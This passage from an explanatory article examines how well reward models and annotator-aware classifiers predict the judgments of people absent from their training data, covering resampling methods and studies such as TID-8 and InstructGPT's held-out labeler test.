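When 20% of responses were random, the first procedure found a significant difference in accuracy with 25,000 responses, while the procedure that kept each rater's responses together found none with up to 50,000. On a second dataset, in which the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of responses needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 1,000 to 5,000.

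*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about benchmarks that use language models as judges. If judges differ in which systems they favor, only adding more judges, not more items, reduces the resulting error.

For pairwise accuracy, the developer should therefore use many people with few labels each and spread those labels over many items. Several labels per item are still useful for measuring the agreement rate and for comparing people on the same items.

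### Resampling whole people

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. To apply it to people, the developer draws as many annotators as the test has, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each annotator's labels are kept together. The developer recalculates the accuracy, repeats the draw and calculation several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, draws whole groups this way.

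If annotators share items and the claim covers new items, the developer should draw people and items independently in each round. Each label's count is the number of times its person was drawn multiplied by the number of times its item was drawn. If a person is drawn twice and an item three times, that person's label on the item counts six times.

Very uneven workloads make the usual standard errors unreliable, even with many annotators. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated 50 US states sized in proportion to their company registrations, which made Delaware far larger than the rest. The usual methods produced far too many false positives, and methods based on the jackknife produced far fewer. The jackknife recalculates the result leaving out one group at a time, so it also shows whether one prolific annotator accounts for the result.

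### Several partitions and paired comparisons

Repeating a test with different people held out makes the result depend less on any one random split, but it doesn't add people. Suppose 40 annotators have many labels each, their accuracies have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the developer tests 20 random halves. The 20 averages would have a standard deviation of about one point. Dividing that by the square root of 20, as if the halves were independent, gives a standard error of 0.2 points. The correct standard error for new people is at least 1.0 points, because all 20 tests used the same 40 annotators. The developer should report the variation between splits separately from an interval based on resampling people.

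Rotation, however, adds people to the test. In the earlier example with 100 annotators, one double split has 200 labels from 20 people. At ρ = 0.02, its standard error is 3.5 points, which is too large to detect a four-point gap. Testing all 25 combinations uses 5,000 labels from 100 people and lowers the standard error to about 0.9 points, ignoring variation between items and between the 25 trained models.

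When two models are tested on the same people, the developer should subtract their scores person by person before averaging. For example, if one model scores 80%, 65% and 50% on three people and another scores 83%, 67% and 54%, the gains are 3, 2 and 4 points, even though each model's scores differ by up to 30 points between people. The standard error of the average gain is 0.6 points, whereas treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give about 12. Miller recommends such paired differences for benchmark questions and gives a version for grouped data. Pairing suits the control of equal size, where both models predict the same people's preferences. It can't be used for the annotator gap, because known and new annotators are different people.

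### Weighting people or labels

A report should state whether its average counts every label equally or every person equally. The results can be far apart:

| Test annotator | Labels | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Eli | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Farah | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Every label equal | 1,000 | 775 | 77.5% |
| Every person equal | | | 63.3% |

If every label counts equally, Dana gets 90% of the weight in the average. The average is then equivalent to one over 1.2 people who each gave the same number of labels. This effective number of people is the square of the total number of labels, divided by the sum of the squares of each person's label count.

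Researchers can weight each person equally to support a claim about the average user, or each label equally to support a claim about the average request. Weighting labels equally works only if heavy labelers resemble heavy users, and paid annotators may label a lot simply because they need the income. A company that knows how much different kinds of customers use its product can weight the test people to match that usage.

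Weighting people equally makes the average noisier when some have very few labels. At 70% accuracy, a score based on five labels has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, yet it counts as much as one based on 500. Setting a minimum number of labels reduces this noise but excludes occasional users, so the report should state the minimum and how many people it excluded.

### The spread across people and the worst-served tenth

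A model with an average accuracy of 70% may predict everyone about equally well, or it may fail a minority. Dong and colleagues therefore report each person's accuracy as well as the mean, and classify people as minority users if they agree with the majority's choice less than half the time. With hundreds of test people, the developer can report the standard deviation of their accuracies and the average for the 10% whom the model predicts worst.

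Both figures need a correction for random error, which makes people look more different than they are. If each person has 40 labels and the model's true accuracy across people averages 70% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The lowest tenth of measured accuracies will average about 53%, while the lowest tenth of true accuracies will average about 59%.

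One check is to pick the worst tenth of people using half of each person's labels, then score them on the other half. In this example that gives about 64%, which is too high because some of the people picked were only unlucky in the first half. The true figure lies between the two results, and more labels per person bring them closer. This is a good reason to collect more labels per person than are needed to estimate average accuracy.

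Individual scores need intervals as well. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples of independent answers. For a person with seven correct predictions out of ten, it runs from 40% to 89%, which is too wide to establish that the model serves that person badly. The number of people matters too, because the worst tenth of the test annotators is only two people if there are 20 annotators, compared with 20 people if there are 200.

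## What happened in subjective language tasks

Whether a tweet is offensive or a joke is funny depends on who is judging, much as the choice between two AI responses does. Datasets for such tasks often include an ID for each annotator and several people's labels for the same text, so researchers can test the same kind of model on known and new annotators. In two studies that did this across a range of tasks, information about annotators helped predict the labels of people in the training data but not those of new annotators.

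### Learned codes for each annotator

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, collected eight datasets in a benchmark called TID-8. Three of them have only three to six annotators. The other five have many more:

- In MultiDomain Agreement, 819 people marked tweets as offensive or not.
- In GoEmotions, 82 people labeled the emotions in Reddit comments, which Deng and colleagues grouped into four classes.
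- In Humor, 1,059 people chose the funnier of two texts or called it a tie.
- In CommitmentBank, 496 people judged on a seven-point scale whether a statement followed from a passage.
- In Sentiment, 1,481 people rated texts on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

Deng and colleagues gave BERT and similar language models two kinds of information about the annotator. An annotator embedding is a list of numbers that belongs to one person, and training adjusts it until it helps to predict that person's labels. An annotation embedding comes from the labels the person has given. The model learns a list of numbers for each possible label, such as "positive", and averages these lists over all the training labels from annotator i:

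$$E_n = \frac{1}{|K_i|}\sum_{k\in K_i} E_{l(k)}$$

Here K_i is the set of training texts that annotator i labeled, and E_{l(k)} is the list for the label that annotator gave text k. If someone called 60% of texts positive and 40% neutral, the result is a 60–40 blend of the two lists. The annotation embedding depends on how often a person used each label, but not on which texts they gave it to. During training, the average leaves out the label the model is trying to predict, because including it would reveal part of the answer.

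The model then adds both embeddings to its representation of the text:

$$E_0 + \alpha_n E_n + \alpha_a E_a$$

E₀ represents a marker at the start of the text that BERT uses for classification, and E_a is the annotator embedding. The model calculates the two weights, α, from the text and the embeddings, so an annotator's habits can count for more on some texts than on others.

In Deng and colleagues' main experiment, every test annotator also had labels in the training set. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues trained on labels from 70% of the annotators and tested on labels from the other 30%. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, averaged over ten runs.

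| Dataset | Known: text only | Known: both embeddings | Change | New: text only | New: both embeddings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | 75.06% | 75.76% | +0.70 | 74.91% | 74.24% | −0.67 |
| GoEmotions | 63.04% | 69.90% | +6.86 | 62.86% | 61.96% | −0.90 |
| Humor | 54.26% | 53.89% | −0.37 | 54.33% | 53.51% | −0.82 |
| CommitmentBank | 40.83% | 44.41% | +3.58 | 40.78% | 40.28% | −0.50 |
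| Sentiment | 47.09% | 64.61% | +17.52 | 43.93% | 37.90% | −6.03 |

Deng and colleagues describe the loss on new annotators as "minimal to none" for every dataset except Sentiment. This is a fair description of the harm, since adding both embeddings lowered accuracy by less than a point on the other four. But the embeddings are meant to raise accuracy, and they did not do so for new annotators. On GoEmotions, they raised accuracy by nearly seven points for annotators seen in training but lowered it by almost one point for new annotators. Deng and colleagues add that unseen annotators were not the paper's main focus and leave better methods for them to future work.

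The pattern is just as clear when each embedding is used alone. The annotator embedding, the annotation embedding and their combination were each compared with the text-only model on all five datasets, for 15 comparisons in total. The embeddings raised accuracy for known annotators in 14 comparisons and lowered it for new annotators in 14. The one gain for new annotators was 0.02 points, on CommitmentBank.

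Humor is the dataset most like preference data, because its annotators compared two texts. Combining the embeddings did not work there, even for known annotators. The annotator embedding alone raised accuracy by 3.9 points for known annotators but lowered it by 0.8 points for new ones.

Neither embedding can contain information about a person absent from training, because no training example has adjusted that person's annotator embedding and there are no labels to average for the annotation embedding. On Sentiment, where the embeddings had helped most, the model had probably come to rely on them. That would explain why it did worse on new people than a model trained without embeddings.

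Much of the gain on Sentiment may have come from how people use a rating scale. Always guessing an annotator's most frequent label scored 49.5%, higher than the 47.1% BERT scored by reading the text. Adding the annotation embedding alone, which contains only label frequencies, raised BERT's accuracy to 62.9%. The model could also have used this embedding to identify annotators, since few people use five labels in exactly the same proportions.

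A product could learn how a new user applies the rating scale from a few labels. Someone who rated ten texts would have an annotation embedding without any retraining, and the model might recover some of the lost accuracy. The results in the table don't show whether this works, because the new annotators supplied no adaptation examples. The benefit might also be smaller for a reward model, because people choosing between two responses don't use a rating scale.

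### Comparing each model with its content-only baseline

On Sentiment, BERT with both embeddings was 26.7 points less accurate for new annotators than for known ones. Missing information about the annotators can't explain the whole drop, because BERT with text alone also scored 3.2 points lower. The two test sets contained different material. The known annotators' test set consists of 1,419 labels on blog posts about aging. About 98% of the labels in the whole dataset are on tweets, so a test set made up of all the labels from certain annotators is mostly tweets.

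A comparison within one split avoids this problem, because both models train on the same labels and face the same people and texts. Write P for accuracy with information about the annotator and C for the content-only baseline. The change in the benefit of that information is

$$(P_{\text{known}}-C_{\text{known}})-(P_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{new}}) = 17.52-(-6.03) = 23.55$$

percentage points. Subtracting the baseline removes whatever makes one test harder than the other for both models. It also shows that the embeddings did harm on new annotators, which a raw score of 37.90% cannot show by itself.

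On the other four datasets, the content-only scores differed by less than 0.2 points between known and new annotators. A text classifier trained on labels from dozens or hundreds of people can thus do about as well for others from the same pool, at least when the texts were in its training data. Deng and colleagues held out people but not texts, so many test texts would also have been in training with another annotator's label.

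### Profiles and identifiers in the input

Unlike a learned code, a description such as "a woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" could in principle be used for annotators who weren't in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a much larger language model could learn from such descriptions. They combined five datasets, including the Sentiment dataset from TID-8, for a total of 147,297 annotations from 2,614 annotators. The datasets cover ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment.

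They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, after giving it a final layer that predicts a rating. Reward models commonly have the same design. Each version of the model received one of four inputs:

- the text alone;
- the text and a profile giving the annotator's age, gender, race and education;
- the text and the annotator's code number;
- the text, the profile and the code number.

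Orlikowski and colleagues trained each version 30 times on each dataset with different random seeds. They measured performance with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible ratings so that a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

On the item split, profiles improved predictions slightly on all five tasks, and code numbers improved them much more. Adding a profile to a code number made no substantial difference, which suggests that the model could learn everything it learned from profiles just by knowing who the person was.

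On the annotator split, profiles and code numbers gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues had expected this for code numbers, but the result for profiles surprised them because people on both sides of the split share attributes such as age and education.

When Deng and colleagues placed code numbers before the text, BERT's accuracy fell on all five datasets, even for known annotators. Llama 3 8B has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base, and in a small supplementary test, code numbers also helped Mistral 7B, another large model, with known annotators. Larger models may therefore be better at using code numbers to recognize individuals, but Llama 3 still could not use them to predict the responses of new annotators.

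This annotator split, as mentioned earlier, let test texts appear in training. In every task, at least 99% of them did.

The content-only baseline had the same advantage, so comparing it with the other versions is fair. Familiar texts could still hide a small benefit from profiles, because a model that has already learned how others rated a text may gain less from a description of a new annotator. A double split, which holds out both annotators and texts, would test this.

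Another limitation is the small number of new annotators in some test sets. There are 297 for sentiment and 102 for politeness, but only 53 each for intimacy and offensiveness and 25 for safety. The confidence intervals come from the 30 training runs, so they measure how much the results vary with the random seed, not with the choice of people. The agreement among the five tasks partly makes up for this. All the annotators were in the United States, so the results cannot establish whether profiles would help more among people from different countries.

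### How profiles worked as identifiers

To find out why profiles helped on the item split, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of four attributes was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most common combinations. In Sentiment, for example, 86 annotators shared the most common profile, that of a white woman in her fifties with some college education.

The largest improvements were for people with unique profiles, which can identify individual annotators, while common profiles brought no consistent gain. If the model had learned how people with a given profile tend to rate texts, common profiles should have been especially useful, because many people in the training data had them.

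Another possible explanation, which Orlikowski and colleagues mention, is that people with unusual profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly, in which case the profile would contain real information about them. Even so, a model could hardly learn what an unusual profile means for a new annotator if nobody in the training data has a similar one.

The same problem affects a much more impressive result. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave BERT a longer profile of each annotator in the Sentiment dataset, with twelve attributes including politics, income, employment and the region where they lived. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5%.

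This test did not hold out any annotators, although the paper is about making predictions for people or groups absent from training. The training set has 59,235 labels from all 1,481 annotators in the dataset, so the 878 annotators who gave the test set's 1,419 labels must also be in the training set. Twelve attributes are enough to identify many of them individually.

Identification may not explain the whole gain, because learned codes for the same annotators reached only 64.6%. Perhaps BERT makes better use of a profile in words than of an added list of numbers. The result supports a claim only about known annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues found almost no benefit for new annotators in the same dataset, but their profiles left out politics, income and region. Repeating the twelve-attribute test with annotators held out would show whether those attributes help with new annotators.

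### When a description should help with strangers

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a description can be useful for new people under certain conditions. Suppose the best prediction for an item differs between two randomly chosen descriptions with probability ε. Suppose also that, for every item and description, the most likely label is at least γ more probable than the next. Then

$$A_{\text{with description}} - A_{\text{without}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

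where each A is the accuracy of the best possible model with that information.

In the earlier example of two equal groups, 80% of one and 40% of the other prefer response A. The more popular response leads by 60 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, so γ is 0.2. Two random people belong to different groups half the time, so ε is 0.5. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 5 points, and the actual gain was 10, from 60% to 70%.

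The theorem is consistent with the results of Orlikowski and colleagues. If most groups prefer the same answer, ε is close to zero and the guaranteed gain almost disappears, even if the groups prefer it by different margins. The theorem also describes the best possible model, whereas a model trained on a few hundred people may miss a weak connection between their backgrounds and their ratings.

Attitudes may be more informative than demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study of sexism and misogyny by Jiang and colleagues, in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographic attributes. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues do not specify how either study split its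 data, so neither result can be counted as evidence about new annotators.

### Reviews by unseen people

A person's own writing is another possible source of information. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests in which the training and test data differ in realistic ways, includes a task in which a model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports 1,252 training reviewers and 1,334 test reviewers, with no overlap and at least 75 reviews per person. This is a double split because people write their own reviews, so holding out a reviewer also holds out their texts.

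A pooled model in *WILDS* predicted 71.9% of unseen reviewers' ratings correctly on average, and it did better on known reviewers. Its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, with a tenth percentile of 53.8%. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, random variation would have put the tenth percentile at 65.4%. The tenth percentile was also low for known reviewers, so the model predicted some people's ratings poorly even after training on their reviews.

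Zhu and colleagues gave a model 20 other reviews by the same new reviewer, without the star ratings. Any benefit from these reviews would be available to a product that has a user's writing but no feedback.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Review text only | 72.2% ± 1.1 | 55.1% ± 0.8 |
| With 20 unlabeled reviews | 73.4% ± 0.1 | 56.4% ± 0.8 |

This is the clearest gain from using information about new people without any labels from them, but it is small. The average rose by 1.2 points, about as much as the margin given for the text-only model. D3G, another method that used information about the reviewer, scored 71.8%, slightly below the text-only model. Zhu and colleagues note that a study of ten datasets often found no improvement from unlabeled data.

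The extra reviews may show how generous a reviewer is, or they may simply give the model more examples of product reviews. Replacing them with 20 reviews by a random stranger would help separate these explanations. Reviews are also an easier case than most preference data, because the person who gave the rating also wrote the text, and their writing reflects how they feel about the product. An annotator who only judges AI responses writes no comparable text. An assistant might have its users' earlier prompts, but these may not reveal much about which answers the users like.

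### A few labels from a new person

Labels from the new person have generally worked better than profiles. Sorensen and colleagues had already found signs of this in tests that split the data by annotator and included adaptation examples.

*Undertone* (2026), a study of images, suggests that the benefit can be small when the model has already learned what most people like. It predicts how a person will rate the beauty of pictures by combining a model learned from other raters with a few of that person's own ratings. It then tests the predictions on held-out pictures that the same person rated. The measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the pictures in the same order as the person and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

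With ten ratings from the person, the correlation was 0.648, only 0.008 higher than with the model of other raters alone. With 100 ratings, it was 0.676, a gain of 0.037. The gain was larger for people whose tastes differed from the crowd's, at 0.067 for the raters hardest to predict. It reached 0.206 on LAPIS, another dataset in the study. Whether a few labels are worth collecting therefore depends on how much the new person differs from the people already in the data. An average over everyone tends to hide this.

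Results can also depend on which labels or comments a model receives. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others judge whether the writer was at fault. Their data contain 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters on 21,000 posts. They tried to predict each verdict from the post and the same person's comments elsewhere on the forum.

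| Comments given to the model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Five chosen at random | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6 |
| All | 65.9% | 55.9 |

Five relevant comments from a person helped more than the person's entire history. Accuracy makes the task look easier than it is, because about 70% of verdicts were in the writer's favor and a model could reach that accuracy by always predicting that verdict. F1 scores are more informative here, and they were also higher with the five comments.

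Henderson and colleagues used an item split, which they call a situation split, because earlier work had found it harder than the alternatives. New items can therefore be harder than new people. With about ten verdicts per post, a model trained on a post can learn what most commenters thought of it. Since the method uses comments instead of looking up a code, it could be applied to new commenters, but the item split doesn't show how well it would work for them.

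### Tests with familiar annotators

Many recent studies of disagreement do not test new annotators. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third Learning With Disagreements competition, in which teams build systems for the same data. In one part, teams predicted the labels of individual annotators in four datasets. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect predictions, and higher values are worse.

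| Task | Annotators | Error from always guessing the most frequent label | Lowest error by a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Detecting irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Rating paraphrases | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Judging what follows from a text | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The improvements were largest in the two datasets with only four annotators, each of whom had labeled most or all of the texts. The leading systems for those datasets also used explanations that the annotators had written for their labels, so the number of annotators may not be why the improvements were larger. In the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only the winning team did significantly better than guessing the most frequent label.

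The overall winner, Opt-ICL, put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into a language model's prompt. These examples improved performance substantially, while demographic information had a negligible effect. Another team, McMaster, found that demographics, particularly nationality and ethnicity, helped its smaller model. However, every test annotator had also appeared in training or development, so McMaster's model could have used demographics to identify individuals, as Llama 3 did in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues.

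Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition did not test generalization to unseen annotators, which they expect to be critical in real applications. The winning approach would be easy to test on new annotators, because their first few labels could go into the prompt. Systems that depend on an annotator's ID number would need a substitute for them.

Research from 2026 has mostly kept the same restriction. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a small add-on to a language model for each annotator on hundreds of that person's labels and explanations. It describes handling new annotators with only a few examples as an unsolved problem for the method.

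In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead group annotators who tend to agree and train a model to predict each group's labels. They tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages and scored the final predictions against the majority's labels. Better results therefore show that the groups help predict the majority's view, but not whether they help predict the views of individuals, known or new. A developer using this method might not have to model thousands of people separately, but a newcomer can join a group only after labeling some of the same texts as its members.

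*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* examines which individuals are hardest to predict, using 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people labeled the same texts differently and what share of the texts the annotator had left unlabeled. They compared both figures with the algorithms' errors, controlling for dataset, algorithm, and each person's number of test labels.

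The algorithms made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others. They did not make significantly larger errors for people who had labeled fewer texts. However, everyone in the study had at least one label in the training data, so the study did not test how the algorithms perform for newcomers with no labels.

The larger errors for people who often disagree with other annotators may reflect consistent minority tastes, which better models could help predict, or random error in their labels, which better models could not fix. Telling the two apart would require repeated labels from the same people.

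## What happened to reward models that give everyone the same score

In subjective language tasks, models that read only the text usually did about as well for new annotators as for known ones. A pooled reward model also ignores who is judging. The usual reference for how such a model does on new annotators is an experiment OpenAI ran for InstructGPT in 2022.

### OpenAI's five-group test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes an experiment in which researchers divided their comparison data into five groups of labelers, with roughly the same amount of data in each. They trained a six-billion-parameter reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, holding out each group once and using three random seeds. The models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by labelers in their training data and 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by held-out labelers,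 a gap of 2.8 percentage points.

An appendix gives the same figures but lists 72.4% as the "inter-group" accuracy, which should mean accuracy on a different group, and 69.6% as the "intra-group" accuracy. That would mean the models predicted new labelers' preferences better than those of the labelers they had learned from. The main text assigns 69.6% to the held-out group and calls it "a small decrease", so the researchers almost certainly swapped the two terms in the appendix.

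The appendix also describes both figures as validation accuracies, so the 72.4% presumably comes from comparisons the models had not trained on. Each comparison usually had only one labeler, so most of the held-out labelers' comparisons were also new to the models. The test is therefore close to a double split, although the researchers don't say whether they kept each group's prompts separate.

Because the groups rotated, every labeler was known in four rounds and new in one, so the gap can't come from one set of people being easier to predict. Differences in the amount of training data can't explain it either, because both accuracies come from the same models.

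The gap is probably real. A caption in the paper describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals. If these margins are also 95% confidence intervals, and the two accuracies vary independently, the gap is between about 1.8 and 3.8 points. If the margins are standard errors, the range is 0.9 to 4.7. Only about 40 people supplied the data, so the design effect may make either range too narrow.

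A pooled model can't adjust to individuals, so it does worse on new people mainly when their average preferences differ from those of the people in training. With about 32 labelers in training, a few people's habits can shift the average. Labelers wrote about a fifth of the training prompts, so the prompts may also have helped the model identify some labelers. The researchers don't say whether labelers ranked responses to their own prompts.

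### How alike the labelers were

The appendix concludes that the reward models also work well for new people, as long as those people are "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". This condition limits the result considerably, because OpenAI had screened everyone in that set, partly on how often their rankings of responses matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Such screening removes people with unusual preferences, whose choices a pooled model would probably predict worst.

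Contractors who passed the screening received the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey about their backgrounds, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Asia. The five-group test is therefore evidence of how well the model would predict the choices of another contractor whom OpenAI screened and trained in the same way, but not the choices of the general public.

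### New judges and new customers

OpenAI also ran two tests of the finished language models, which people sometimes confuse with the test of the reward model.

| What was new | What the researchers measured | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers from the same screened team | How often the reward model predicted their choices | The reward model will predict similar contractors slightly less well |
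| Unscreened labelers from the same vendors | How often they preferred each finished model's answers | InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 does not depend on the tastes of the training labelers |
| Customers with no prompts in the training data | How often labelers preferred each model's answers to their prompts | InstructGPT answers new customers' requests well, in the labelers' judgment |

The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the training labelers did. They also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6% for the training labelers. The researchers don't explain the difference. The higher agreement doesn't show that unscreened people have more uniform tastes, because they may have judged clearer pairs.

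Two groups can give a finished model the same win rate while disagreeing about many individual answers. Suppose the new labelers reverse the training labelers' choice on 10% of pairs, half in InstructGPT's favor and half against it. The win rate stays the same, but a reward model that predicted the training labelers perfectly would mispredict the new labelers' choices on all of those pairs.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found a similar pattern in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Both groups ranked the six language models in the same order. But on the 2,885 pairs where neither group was split, the crowdworkers and experts picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

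Some of those reversals would happen even if crowdworkers and experts had identical tastes. If everyone had an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response, two pairs whose members agreed with each other would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha did not compare the result with randomly mixed pairs of annotators. That comparison would show how much of the 9.2% reflects a real difference between the groups.

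The ranking stayed the same partly because most of the six models had win rates that were far enough apart. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, and Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models over the same range would change 86% of the time. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons. With such a large lead, new labelers could disagree with the training labelers about many answers and still prefer InstructGPT overall.

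Contractors also judged the answers in the customer test, so it doesn't show what the new customers themselves preferred. The customers may also have been fairly similar to one another, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

The researchers report only how the unscreened labelers judged the finished models. A stronger test would have measured how well the reward model predicted those labelers' individual choices.

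### How large a drop of 2.8 points is

The reward model correctly predicted about 69.6% of held-out labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers in its training data. This 2.8-point drop is an eighth of its 22.4-point advantage over guessing for the known labelers.

Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted known labelers' choices about as well as a randomly chosen colleague would, and new labelers' choices three points less accurately. A good pooled model could do better than a colleague because it can learn what most people prefer, while any one colleague is sometimes in the minority.

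How much better depends on where people disagree, as in the earlier example with a 72% agreement rate. A formula gives the limits for any agreement rate. On a single item, let d be the majority's lead: 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous. The best possible pooled model always sides with the majority and is right with probability (1 + d)/2. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability (1 + d²)/2. Averaging over items gives the agreement rate a and the highest possible accuracy A_max:

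$$a=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad A_{\max}=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d]}{2}$$

Since d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. Therefore

$$a \;\le\; A_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree 73% of the time, the best pooled model is between 73% and 84% accurate. Its accuracy is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of the items and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every item divides people 84 to 16.

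| Agreement rate | Best accuracy if disagreement is concentrated in some items | Best accuracy if it is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 73% (InstructGPT's training labelers) | 73% | 84% |
| 77% (its unscreened labelers) | 77% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If the maximum accuracy for InstructGPT's labelers was 73%, the reward model nearly reached it for known labelers, and the 2.8-point gap between known and new labelers accounts for most of its shortfall on new ones. If the maximum was 84%, the model fell about 14 points short on new labelers, and the gap accounts for only a fifth of that, so improving the model for everyone would matter more than closing the gap.

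The formula assumes that people always choose one of the two responses. InstructGPT's labelers could also declare a tie, and if the agreement rate counts a tie by one labeler and a choice by another as a disagreement, the true maximum may be higher.

To find out which case applies, researchers need more than three labels per item, because the probability that three people all agree also depends only on the average of d². Four people would be unanimous on 53% of items in the concentrated case and 50% in the even one, a difference that takes many items to detect. With ten people, the figures are 46% and 17%. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the Community Alignment dataset, which has at least ten annotators for more than 2,500 of its prompts and sets of responses.

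### How a small gap can hide poor service

Suppose 70% of people always prefer the shorter of two good answers and 30% always prefer the longer one. A pooled model that favors short answers scores 70% on both known and new annotators, so the gap between them is zero. But it is wrong every time for the people who prefer long answers. Adding annotators to the training data would not help them, because the majority would still prefer short answers.

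Disagreement about length is common in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and vague prompts were also common, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these reasons without asking the annotators, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement is not due to carelessness.

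Zhang and colleagues next checked whether reward models detect such disagreement. Ideally, a model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided and very different scores when they agree. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a pair on which people agree. Random guessing would score 0.5. They trained the models in the table on MultiPref, starting from Llama 3 8B.

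| Reward model | Accuracy | AUROC for diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One score, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| One score, trained on every label | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| An average score and a spread, trained on every label | 66.4% | 0.615 |

The first and third models were almost equally accurate, but only the third detected disagreement better than guessing. Developers who measured only accuracy would miss this difference, whether they tested on known or new annotators. The models that give one score detected disagreement slightly worse than guessing, even after training on every annotator's label. Zhang and colleagues infer that a language model trained on such scores would learn to favor one point of view where people are divided. They tested the models on new examples but did not hold out annotators, so their results don't show how large the annotator gap is.

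*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much smaller study, points the same way. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. Their average estimates correlated with the predictions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, at 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 with several good answers. The annotators were guessing what other people would want, so the study doesn't measure how well the model predicts anyone's actual choices.

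The candidate responses can also hide differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone writing to a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, religious and secular annotators may well choose the same one, and a test that holds out the religious annotators would show little or no gap.

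Asking a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values" made such differences easier to see. The share of sets with at least one response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60% on average across models. Repeating the five-group test with responses like these would show whether the gap was small because the original responses were similar.

### Tests on other populations

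Direct repeats of OpenAI's experiment are hard to find, especially ones that hold out a whole country, vendor or demographic group and compare the result with accuracy on known annotators. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

In the seven-country PRISM test described earlier, tuning on data from compatriots raised the average accuracy of a small OpenAssistant model by 3.6 points. Oh and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a newer model with eight billion parameters, which scored 62.6% before tuning and 62.9% after.

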